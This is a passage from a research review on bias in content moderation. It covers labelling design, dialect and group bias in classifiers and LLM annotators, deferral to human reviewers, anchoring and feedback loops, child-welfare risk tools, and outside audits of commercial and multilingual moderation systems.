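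The effect of the single screen on offensive-language labels did carry over to the classifiers. Classifiers trained on the other four versions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but the single-screen classifier agreed with them at only 0.68 to 0.75. So a small choice in the design of a labelling form can affect a classifier trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues did not compare dialects, so their results can't show whether this affects some groups more than others. Their design would suit that question well if it compared labels from speakers and non-speakers of African American English instead of labels from the five forms. They have published the labels along with labellers' demographic details, so other researchers could at least start to investigate.

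The wording of the question can also make a classifier harsher. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule forbade three features, such as obscene language in comments. One set of labellers saw only a list of features and said whether each was present. The researchers counted an item as a violation if a labeller marked any feature as present. Another set saw the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 labels of each kind.

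Labellers found fewer violations when they judged whether the rule was broken than when they judged features, although the two methods should logically give the same answer. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than eight points for clothes and comments. It remained when labellers who judged features were also told the setting. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm somebody, whereas a mistake about a feature is only a factual error.

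Classifiers trained on the feature labels inherited the harshness, producing more false positives in all four settings when tested against labellers' direct judgements about the rule. On average, they lost as much accuracy as if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been made wrong at random, or at least half of the data had been discarded. For comments, switching to the rule question improved accuracy by about 5.5%, while training a larger model on the feature labels improved it by only 2.1%.

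The evidence is weaker for comments than for pictures. Only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different labels under the two questions, and chance alone can produce up to 5% at the threshold used. The main evidence for comments is therefore the small average shift, and some comparisons of the comment classifiers were not statistically significant. Balagopalan and colleagues also give little evidence about whether the effect differs between groups. Switching to feature labels raised the predicted rate of violations by 14.6 points for comments that mentioned women and 13.5 points for those that mentioned men.

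Even so, the finding suggests one way the harshness could fall more heavily on some groups. If a platform asked labellers whether a post contains an obscene word and treated every "yes" as a violation, groups who use such words harmlessly would lose the most posts, even if no labeller were prejudiced or ignorant.

#### Men's and women's labels

In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten online workers. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, and tested each on ratings from men, women and both. On average, women rated comments slightly less toxic than men did, and women agreed with one another slightly less than men did (0.47 against 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement).

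| Training labels | Toxic comments caught, by men's ratings | Toxic comments caught, by women's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 46% | 42% |
| Women's | 47% | 43% |

In this experiment, changing who supplied the training labels moved the result by one point, while changing who supplied the test labels moved it by four. A platform that carefully recruits a mixed group of people to label its training data but tests the classifier against one group's labels could miss the larger effect.

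However, the four-point difference may have little to do with gender. Women made up 28.6% of the workers, so a typical comment had about three women's ratings and five or six men's. Binns and colleagues built each verdict from ten ratings drawn at random with repeats allowed, so they used the same few women's ratings repeatedly. That would make the women's averages less steady and harder to predict, whatever their views.

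In the results that Binns and colleagues report, the classifiers missed a larger share of the comments that women found toxic than of those that men found toxic, but did about equally well on comments that men or women found acceptable. This doesn't match their conclusion that the classifiers were unfair to women because they wrongly flagged more comments that women found acceptable. They presented the study as a demonstration of a method rather than a finding about gender, and it is most useful as a demonstration.

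#### Stereotypes about the groups in a post

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) tried to trace stereotypes from labellers to classifier errors. They asked 857 Americans to rate the warmth and competence of a typical member of each of eight groups, including Muslims, immigrants and women, and then to label 56 posts that mentioned those groups. For each extra point of competence labellers gave a group on an eight-point scale, they marked about 3% more posts about it as hate speech. Labellers apparently protected the groups they respected, so moderation based on their labels would leave more hatred of less respected groups online.

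Their next study used 27,665 posts from Gab, which 18 trained annotators had labelled. This time they measured stereotypes in language, by how closely a program trained on Wikipedia associated each group's name with words for competence or warmth. Contrary to the earlier result, posts about groups associated with competence were less likely to be labelled as hate. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that training had made these annotators more alert to hatred of marginalised groups, or that Gab users attacked those groups more.

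Finally, they trained three kinds of classifier on the Gab posts, each 100 times on different subsets. All three produced more false positives for posts about groups associated in language with low competence or little warmth. The pattern for missed hate speech differed across the three. The classifiers were weak, with average F1 scores between 35 and 48.

None of the three studies traces labellers' stereotypes into a classifier. The classifiers learned from labels by people other than the 857 labellers, and the later studies did not measure any labeller's beliefs. The false positives also have a simpler possible explanation. If most posts that mention a group attack it, a classifier can learn to treat the group's name as a sign of hate, even when every label is correct. Davidson and colleagues describe an earlier case in which Perspective gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man" after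 learning from comments that used "gay" as an insult. To test the role of stereotypes, researchers could train classifiers on the labels of people with different beliefs about a group, using the same posts for each.

### Newer language models

Recent tests still find bias against African American English, but they give less evidence about its source. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a public toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the standard English ones. Ghimire assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, so the test has the same weakness as the 2019 tests. The classifier is also an older kind of model trained on labelled comments, not a large language model.

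For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 20 short messages in both standard English and African American English. The two versions of each message differed only in dialect features such as "ain't" or a missing "is". Between January and March 2026, he asked 19 LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, whether each message was toxic. Eighteen labeled the African American English version toxic more often, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. All 19 also rated it as angrier, by an average of 15.3 points.

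This design removes both the word-list problem and the assumption of equal toxicity. Its results also suggest that grammar and spelling can matter on their own, contrary to what Harris and colleagues found with their weaker comparison. The main doubt is whether 20 messages written for an experiment represent how people write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used real tweets and found that six openly available models preferred standard English, with sentence structure the strongest trigger. However, that study did not test whether the models would flag a post as a violation.

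Neither study traces the preference to labels. LLMs learn from ordinary text before people rate or correct their answers, so bias against a dialect could enter through the text, the ratings or both. Törnberg found one sign that later training can change a bias. The models rated people with Black-sounding names as slightly more hireable than people with white-sounding names, but rated writers of African American English as much less hireable. He suggests that developers corrected the bias auditors most often look for, but not the less visible one.

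Research on moderation still relies heavily on the older experiments. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) cites the 2019 studies by Sap and Davidson as evidence that training data passes dialect bias to classifiers. To measure how much of the bias in a current system comes from labellers, researchers could train two copies of an LLM on the same random sample of posts, one with labels from people who speak African American English and the other with labels from people who don't. They could then test both copies on matched sentences to see whether the dialect gap differs.

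## Experiments on people who review a machine's decisions

Platforms send doubtful posts to human reviewers partly because they hope the reviewers will correct the machine's biases. Studies of people reviewing machine decisions, most of them outside moderation, show that review can narrow, widen or create gaps between groups. The effect depends largely on which cases reach the reviewers and what they know besides the machine's answer.

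### How deferral works

Under deferral, a platform compares each post's score with two cut-offs, as TikTok does when it labels videos. If the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.9, for example, posts scoring below 0.2 stay up, posts scoring above 0.9 come down automatically, and reviewers decide the rest.

The cut-offs may be the same for everyone, but one group can still have more posts in the middle band. A classifier that has seen little of a dialect may give many posts in it middling scores, for example. Suppose the machine gets 2% of the posts it decides wrong and reviewers get 10% of theirs wrong, whatever the group. If 5% of group A's posts and 25% of group B's go to reviewers, the total error rates are:

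- Group A: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%
- Group B: 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4.0%

Group B's error rate is two thirds higher, although neither the classifier nor the reviewers treat the groups differently. An auditor who tested the classifier and the reviewers separately would find no gap.

Whether review harms group B depends on how often the machine would have got the posts in the middle band wrong. These posts are usually harder. If the machine would have got 30% of them wrong, leaving everything to it would produce error rates of 3.4% for group A and 9.0% for group B, so review would help both groups, and group B more. If it would have got only 2% of them wrong, review would add mistakes. A platform can find out by recording the machine's verdict on deferred posts and having people who know the dialect check a sample.

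### Mistakes the machine is sure of

Deferral can't catch mistakes that the machine makes with high confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained classifiers on five datasets, one of which held 448,000 online comments labelled for toxicity. They set aside more and more of each classifier's predictions, starting with the least confident, and measured accuracy on the rest. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. But accuracy for the group with the most errors in each dataset fell on one dataset and didn't rise steadily on three others, including the comments.

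On the fifth dataset, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group but the gap between groups widened. When the classifier declined half of all cases, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

When many of a classifier's errors are confident ones, deferring its low-confidence cases to human reviewers can lower its accuracy on the cases it still decides. Suppose a classifier labels 40 of 100 posts in a dialect correctly. It has low confidence on 60 of the posts and labels 30 of those correctly. If the platform defers those 60, the classifier gets only 10 of the remaining 40 right, so its accuracy drops from 40% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of symmetrical distributions of confidence, deferring low-confidence cases raises accuracy for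 a group if the classifier was right more than half the time on that group before deferral, and lowers it otherwise.

Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy. When they trained classifiers to reduce the error of the worst-served group instead of the average error, declining cases improved accuracy for every group. This training requires data that records group membership, which moderation datasets often lack. The groups in the comments dataset were defined by whether a comment mentioned Christianity and whether it was toxic, not by who wrote it. The models they used are now old, and they did not study what reviewers would do with the declined cases. Their experiment showed that deferral can fail the group that most needs it, but did not measure how often this happens in current systems.

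### Choosing which cases to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) argue in *Predict Responsibly* that a system deciding whether to defer a case should consider how well the reviewer will do, as well as its own uncertainty. The usual method applies a fixed penalty each time the classifier defers a case. Their method, learning to defer, replaces that penalty with the reviewer's expected error on the case. Suppose the machine has a 30% chance of misjudging a post in some dialect, and the fixed penalty is equivalent to a 20% chance of error. The usual method sends the post to a reviewer. But if reviewers misread 40% of such posts, the machine should decide, and learning to defer takes this into account.

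Madras and colleagues tested the method on the COMPAS data and on health insurance records. They had no record of real reviewers' decisions, so they trained a second program to stand in for a reviewer and gave it access to extra information. In one test on the COMPAS data, they made the stand-in unreliable by reversing its predictions about younger defendants 30% of the time. The system sent it more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones', and the best combinations of the two programs were more accurate than either alone. When the stand-in was strongly biased, the system deferred to it at different rates for the two groups to offset the bias.

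These results show that the method works when somebody knows the right answers. In moderation, the recorded answer is often the reviewer's own verdict, so the reviewer appears never to make a mistake. Madras and colleagues prove that if the reviewer's error is the same on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to the older method. A platform that treats its reviewers as always right would therefore lose the whole advantage over the older method. To keep that advantage, it would need separate verdicts from people who understand the posts better than its ordinary reviewers do.

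*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) uses deferral to equalise errors between groups. If two groups break the rules at different rates, an imperfect classifier generally can't equalise all four of these measures: the false positive rate, the miss rate, precision, and the share of harmless posts among those it leaves up. The paper shows that all four can be equal among the posts the machine decides, provided the platform defers the right ones. The table gives an invented example with accurate scores, meaning that 10% of posts scoring 0.1 and 80% of posts scoring 0.8 break the rules.

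| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts scoring 0.1 | 800 | 600 |
| Posts scoring 0.8 | 200 | 400 |
| Posts sent to reviewers | 200 scoring 0.1 | 200 scoring 0.8 |
| Posts left to the machine | 600 scoring 0.1, 200 scoring 0.8 | 600 scoring 0.1, 200 scoring 0.8 |

In each group, the machine now removes 200 posts, of which 160 break the rules, and leaves up 600, of which 60 break the rules, so its error rates are the same for both groups. The difference between the groups is now entirely in the posts sent to reviewers, where 20 of the 200 from group A break the rules, compared with 160 of the 200 from group B. Reviewers who notice this pattern might come to expect violations from group B.

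The platform could also match the rates by deferring posts from just one group, either 500 of group A's low-scoring posts or 250 of group B's high-scoring ones. Canetti and colleagues tried all three approaches on the COMPAS data, deferring only white defendants, only Black defendants, or equal shares of both. They warn that equal rates on the cases the machine decides don't guarantee anything about the process as a whole. Computer scientists writing for The Conversation recommend this kind of deferral for content moderation, but they also say that it "concentrates" the potential for bias in the decisions people make.

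Every such scheme is limited by how much time reviewers have. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 2023 figures of 60 billion Facebook posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer. They point out that fixed cut-offs don't account for the length of the queue. Their algorithm sends a post for review only when the expected loss from leaving it to the machine exceeds the loss from delaying other posts.

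The algorithm also accounts for how much posts of the same kind vary in harmfulness. Posts that contain a reclaimed slur might look clearly harmful on average but include many friendly ones, so reviewing them could prevent more mistakes than reviewing a borderline kind of post whose examples are all similar. Lykouris and Weng also reserve one place in the queue for posts whose labels would be most useful for training the classifier, which counters the problem of selective labels.

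In simulations, this approach did better than methods that ignore the queue. However, the model assumes that reviewers can always tell whether a post is harmful, and it doesn't compare groups. Delay can be unfair even when every final verdict is right. In the example with 5% and 25% of posts going to reviewers, group B's posts are five times as likely to wait in the queue. If the platform hides posts while they wait, group B's posts are also five times as likely to be hidden.

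### When people see the machine's answer first

Reviewers' error rates, which this report has so far treated as fixed, can change when reviewers anchor on the machine's suggestion. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main task, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccines in New York, using a list of 20 themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw labels from GPT-4, an LLM, as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted options on the form.

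| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between GPT-4's labels and those chosen by at least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five people had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1, measured against the people's majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The 0.79 comes from the condition with plain-text suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, and its score rose by 0.32 only because it was measured against the labels of people who had seen its answers. The score of Llama, an LLM from Meta, rose similarly when people saw its suggestions, from 0.44 to 0.79. A platform that asks reviewers to confirm automated removals and reports the share they confirmed risks inflating that share in the same way if the reviewers know what the machine decided.

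Majority voting probably made the effect look larger than it was for any one person. If five people decide independently, and each person's chance of accepting a suggested label rises from 45% to 70%, the chance that a majority accepts it rises from 41% to 84%, a jump like the one in the table.

The suggestions changed the findings as well as the scores. Without them, a majority marked only four excerpts as showing that somebody had based a vaccine decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions in plain text, a majority marked 19. People also felt more confident with suggestions, but they didn't work faster. They averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's help, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how useful the suggestions were.

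Schroeder and colleagues can't tell whether the suggestions made the labels worse, because people with 20 themes to remember may have overlooked some that a suggestion could have reminded them of. The task was deliberately ambiguous, and experts might resist suggestions more. The experiment also did not compare groups. But if a model misjudges one dialect more often than another, reviewers who accept most of its suggestions will also misjudge that dialect more often.

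Researchers can hide the machine's answer from the first reviewer. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026), a person and an LLM separately labelled whether claims from posts on a white supremacist forum deserved fact-checking. Where they disagreed, or the LLM gave inconsistent answers, a second person decided without knowing which label came from the machine. This stops the second person from favouring a label because it came from the machine, though seeing the two labels may still narrow the options they consider. Any mistake that the first person and the LLM share also remains, because nobody checks those cases again.

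### From labels to a classifier and back to people

Anchoring on a machine's decision may also affect a reviewer's later judgements. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2024), Glickman and Sharot tracked a small bias as it passed from people to a classifier and then to other people.

In the first stage of the experiment, 50 people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and said whether the faces in each set were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53.08% of the time.

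Glickman and Sharot then trained an image classifier on those 5,000 answers. It classified 65.33% of 300 new sets as more sad, although half of them were more happy, so the three-point bias in the answers had grown to 15 points. The bias seems to have grown because the labels were noisy, since people had been right about only 63% of the sets. When the researchers used correct labels with a three-point bias added, the classifier's bias stayed at three points. When they used random labels with the same added bias, it classified every set as more sad. Theory predicts this amplification when a classifier can't distinguish the cases that labellers got wrong from those they got right.

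Finally, 50 new people did the task alone and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In 300 further trials, they gave an answer, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. Their initial answer in each trial drifted towards the classifier's. On average, 56.3% of these initial answers were "more sad", and the share rose from 50.72% in the first block of trials to 61.44% in the last. People hadn't yet seen the classifier's answer for the same set, so they weren't simply copying it.

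Three more groups of 50 show how much of this was due to the answers and how much to the belief that they came from a machine.

| Source of the answers | Source the researchers named | People changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "more sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | AI | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Classifier | A person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
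| People | A person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

People changed their answers two to three times as often when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI. They also learned more bias from the classifier's answers than from other people's, partly because the classifier's answers were more biased. The people whose answers were used for comparison had chosen "more sad" only 54.8% of the time.

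In another experiment, people estimated what share of moving dots was heading right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 points raised their estimates by two points. The two effects were about equally large relative to baseline, but people thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. Reviewers may therefore be poor judges of whether a biased system is affecting them.

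The effect also appeared in a judgement about race and sex. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the pictures were of white men. People picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. There was no such rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns instead.

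The face experiment went through the loop only once. Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they didn't train a second classifier on the shifted answers to see whether the bias kept growing. They also don't know how long the shift lasts. Judging faces that appear for half a second is not much like deciding whether a post breaks a written rule. Still, live moderation has all the parts of the loop, because reviewers see the classifier's output every day and the next classifier may learn from their verdicts.

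### Where workers narrowed a racial gap

The best-known evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of automatically investigating every child scoring 15 or more. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was nine percentage points when workers decided, and would have been 20 under the automatic rule.

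The county then supplied corrected data, and the same researchers published new figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Automatic rule (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
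| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The result doesn't depend much on using 15 as the cut-off. In the corrected data, a cut-off of 10 would give a gap of about 14 points, and investigating only the children whose scores triggered a mandatory recommendation would give a gap of about 12 points.

In the original data, workers declined to investigate 22.3% of all Black children and 17.6% of all white children despite a high score. These figures don't establish that workers spotted and overruled scores that were unfair to Black families, because a larger share of Black children had high scores in the first place. Among children with high scores, workers declined to investigate 31% of Black children and 35% of white children. Among children with lower scores, they investigated 45% of Black children and about 40% of white children, as calculated from the published totals. Workers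 therefore investigated Black children slightly more often within each band, perhaps because scores also differed within the bands.

The gap narrowed because workers often overruled the score in both directions, which pulled the two groups' rates together. Disagreement unrelated to race can produce this effect on its own. If workers reverse a share *q* of recommendations at random, the gap shrinks to 1 − 2*q* times its original size. With 30% reversed, the 17.9-point gap would shrink to 7.2 points, almost exactly what Stapleton and colleagues found. The gap in accuracy between Black and white children would shrink from 13.6 points to 5.4, and the actual gap was 5.8.

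Overall accuracy also does not settle whether the workers' overrides were sensible. The automatic rule was 4.5 points more accurate than the workers in the original data and 2 points less accurate in the corrected data. A decision counts as right or wrong depending on whether authorities later removed the child from home or received another report, but an investigation can itself change both outcomes.

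Better evidence comes from a technical fault that caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes an earlier study which found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. Random overrides would not produce that pattern, so the workers must have had other information that led them to doubt the score.

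#### What the workers had besides the score

Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 workers and supervisors to find out what that information was. Workers said the tool did not properly account for the caller's allegations. They also thought it gave families high scores for having used public services and low scores if they could pay for private help. Black families had more contact with public services on average, so correcting for these scores could narrow the racial gap even if a worker never thought about race. Five caseworkers did consider race, because they believed people report Black families too readily.

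These explanations are plausible, but the researchers had shown the workers figures on the racial gap before asking about it, which may have influenced their answers. The interviews took place in 2021, about three years after the decisions in the data.

The order of work may also have mattered. A caseworker gathered the facts and made a recommendation before running the tool, then passed the report to a supervisor, who could discuss it with colleagues. Answering first did not protect participants from a biased classifier in Glickman and Sharot's experiment, but they had only glimpsed some faces, whereas the caseworkers had a detailed report and county records. Supervisors also had the authority to disagree, and they overruled 21% of the mandatory recommendations to investigate.

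Experience may make workers rely less on an algorithm's scores. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that newer workers followed the tool's scores more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions before the tool arrived. It found no evidence that the link between experience and decisions differed by the child's race, so relying less on the scores does not by itself show that a worker is fairer.

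#### When the score corrects the people

Rittenhouse and colleagues object that Cheng's automatic rule was purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. They used records from 2010 to 2020 to compare decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, workers were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate reports about Black children than reports about white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also reduced the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or about half.

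Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the tool made investigation the default unless a supervisor overruled it. The tool apparently made people's decisions on these reports more consistent. Two of the three researchers helped develop the tool, and their estimate assumes that the gap would have followed its earlier trend without it. Stapleton and colleagues' simpler comparison, over a shorter period, shows a much smaller fall, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Both results are consistent with the finding that workers using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool alone would have.

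*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment elsewhere, also found that access to a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigations, in this case among low-risk children. It suggests that a low score may have given workers something to judge by other than a stereotype. But Rittenhouse and colleagues note that only 4% of the children involved with the service there were Black, so the result may not hold in other places.

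Letting reviewers overrule a machine can also widen a gap between groups, because reviewers can act on their prejudice as well as their knowledge. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Albright of judges who received risk scores when setting bail. The judges departed from the recommendations more harshly for Black defendants, which produced a larger racial gap than either the recommendations alone or the judges' earlier practice.

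Content moderators often lack the conditions that seem to have helped caseworkers in Allegheny County. A reviewer with less than a minute for a video in an unfamiliar dialect has little other information to weigh against the machine's score, and may have no colleague to ask. Platforms would come closer to the caseworkers' conditions if they sent the video to someone who speaks the dialect and hid the score until that person had made a decision.

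## Outside tests of moderation systems in use

People outside a company can seldom see its training data or labels, but they can often send posts to its classifier and record how it classifies them. This method, called black-box testing, measures the finished system, in which training may have amplified or reduced the labellers' mistakes.

The simplest method is to take posts that people have already labelled, run them through the system, and count the false positives and false negatives for each group or language. The counts are only as accurate as the labels. Comparing groups this way also assumes that their posts are equally hard to judge.

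Matched pairs, such as Törnberg's messages in two varieties of English, avoid both problems. A tester changes one thing in a sentence, such as replacing "gay" with "straight", and compares the scores, so nobody has to decide whether the sentence breaks a rule. But this method can only detect bias related to the changes testers think to make.

Testers can also use a functional test suite, a collection of short posts grouped into sets that each check one ability, such as telling an insult from a quotation of it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the best-known suite, *HateCheck*, after interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. It has 3,728 English posts in 29 sets. Most come from templates filled with the names of seven groups, and the harmless posts differ only slightly from hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants". Five trained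 annotators checked each post, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed with the intended verdict. The labels are therefore unusually reliable, but the suite leaves out the disputed posts that give reviewers the most trouble.

### Five commercial services

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five services that score posts for other organisations' websites: one each from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The team sent about five million queries, all in English, between March and August 2024. The table shows results on two of their four datasets. HateXplain contains mostly open abuse, while ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that imply something hateful without using a slur.

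| Service | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 44.2% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 76.8% | 4.0% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 61.2% | 10.3% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 41.1% | 8.9% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 42.3% | 20.6% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% miss rate for OpenAI on ToxiGen is probably a mistake. Half of the ToxiGen sentences were hateful, so that miss rate and a false positive rate of 5.6% would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but Hartmann and colleagues report 70.3%. That accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%. For the other four services, the ToxiGen error rates match the reported accuracy.

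All five services flagged a large share of the harmless posts in HateXplain, and most of them missed at least half of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. Systems that rely heavily on particular words would produce this pattern. These rates don't apply to ordinary conversation, because HateXplain is full of posts that resemble abuse. On Civil Comments, a collection of longer comments, Perspective wrongly flagged only 3.3% of the harmless comments.

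The error rates also depend on thresholds, which a website using these services can set for itself. A measure called AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a system scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, so it ranked the sentences fairly well even though it missed three quarters of the hateful ones at the testers' threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more.

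Companies' own figures can look better than outside ones because of the data used in the tests. Jigsaw reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues also measured 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three datasets.

Google's service had the worst result for a single group, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 harmless ones. Most services missed a lot of hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's tended to miss hate against Asian and Latino people. These results group posts by the people they mention, not by who wrote them, so they show that harmless posts about Jewish people were at risk but don't establish that Jewish users would lose more posts than others.

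#### Swapping the names of groups

Hartmann and colleagues also made about 35,000 matched pairs by replacing the name of a minority group with the name of a majority group. Most minority names raised the hate score, which runs from 0 to 1. The average rise was 0.24 for "gay" but only 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". In most tests, names for Latino people got lower scores than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

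The two methods sometimes gave different results. Google's service did badly on posts about Muslims, yet swapping in "Muslim" had little effect on its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that it may have reacted to related words such as "Islam" instead. A service could therefore pass a matched-pair test and still do badly on posts about a group.

The team masked words in individual posts and measured how the score changed to find out what had caused the errors. Names of groups often raised the scores of harmless posts above the threshold, while words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores of hateful posts below it. Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives in this sample and 6% of Perspective's.

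They also found mistakes in the test data's labels. They judged that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful, and that between 7% and 12% of each service's supposed misses were harmless. They were unsure about many others. Some of the measured error therefore came from the labelling rather than from the services.

### Eleven languages

Tests in English can't show how a system treats speakers of other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compared five openly available systems in eleven languages. Two of its three authors are founders of Tuteliq, a company that builds systems for detecting online harm, and the third is a senior adviser there. They argue that moderation should judge what a message does rather than the words in it. Tuteliq works on systems of that kind, so they have an interest in finding that existing systems depend too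 much on words. But they tested no Tuteliq product, used public test posts, and released their code and every system's answers for others to check.

The English posts came from HateCheck and the rest from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which has similar tests in ten more languages. Native speakers wrote or checked the non-English posts. The systems were a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three guard models, which are LLMs trained to detect harmful requests to chatbots. Each system had to separate implicit hate from harmless posts that look like hate, such as a reply that quotes an insult to condemn it. Implicit hate contains no slur, swearword or open insult.

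The researchers compared each system's AUC with the accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same posts. They averaged each speaker's accuracy on hateful posts and on harmless posts so that both kinds counted equally. Testing five systems in eleven languages gave 55 comparisons, and the system scored reliably lower than the speakers in 51 of them. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had called 55% of the harmless posts hateful. The guard models matched the French speakers mainly because the speakers' own accuracy, measured against the suite's labels, was low.

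The table shows some of the results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a guard model released in 2025.

| Language | Harmless posts flagged | Implicit hate missed | Model's AUC | Native speakers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| French | 30.3% | 12.1% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger version of Qwen3Guard had an average AUC of 0.81 in the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, compared with 0.65 for a much smaller version. In Arabic, the larger version's AUC was only slightly higher, at 0.59 compared with 0.55, and in Hindi both versions had an AUC of 0.54. The gap between the best and worst languages was therefore 0.29 for the larger version and 0.20 for the smaller one. PolyGuard, a third guard model about as large as the bigger Qwen3Guard, had a gap of 0.33.

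Some gap between the best and worst languages would appear even if a system treated them all alike. With a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and 100 test posts per language, luck alone produces an average gap of 9.2 percentage points. The researchers estimated the effect of luck on their results by shuffling the answers between languages. For the larger Qwen3Guard, they expected luck to produce a gap of 23.5 points in missed hate but found a gap of 68.6, so luck alone does not explain the difference in protection. The difference in how often it flagged harmless posts was no larger than luck would produce.

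That is strong evidence that these guard models protect speakers of some languages far less than others, at least on this test. It is weaker evidence that the gap generally grows with capability, because it comes from three models. The models were also trained to judge requests to chatbots, not the posts they were tested on. The Hindi result covers only Hindi written in Latin letters, which is common online but isn't the language's usual script.

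### Silencing and lack of protection

The model could barely tell hateful Hindi posts from harmless ones. It flagged 22.9% of the hateful posts and 19.9% of the harmless ones, compared with 91.4% and 26.2% in English. Hindi also has the lowest false positive rate in the table, so an auditor who counted only harmless posts wrongly flagged would miss this problem and conclude that the model treats Hindi speakers best.

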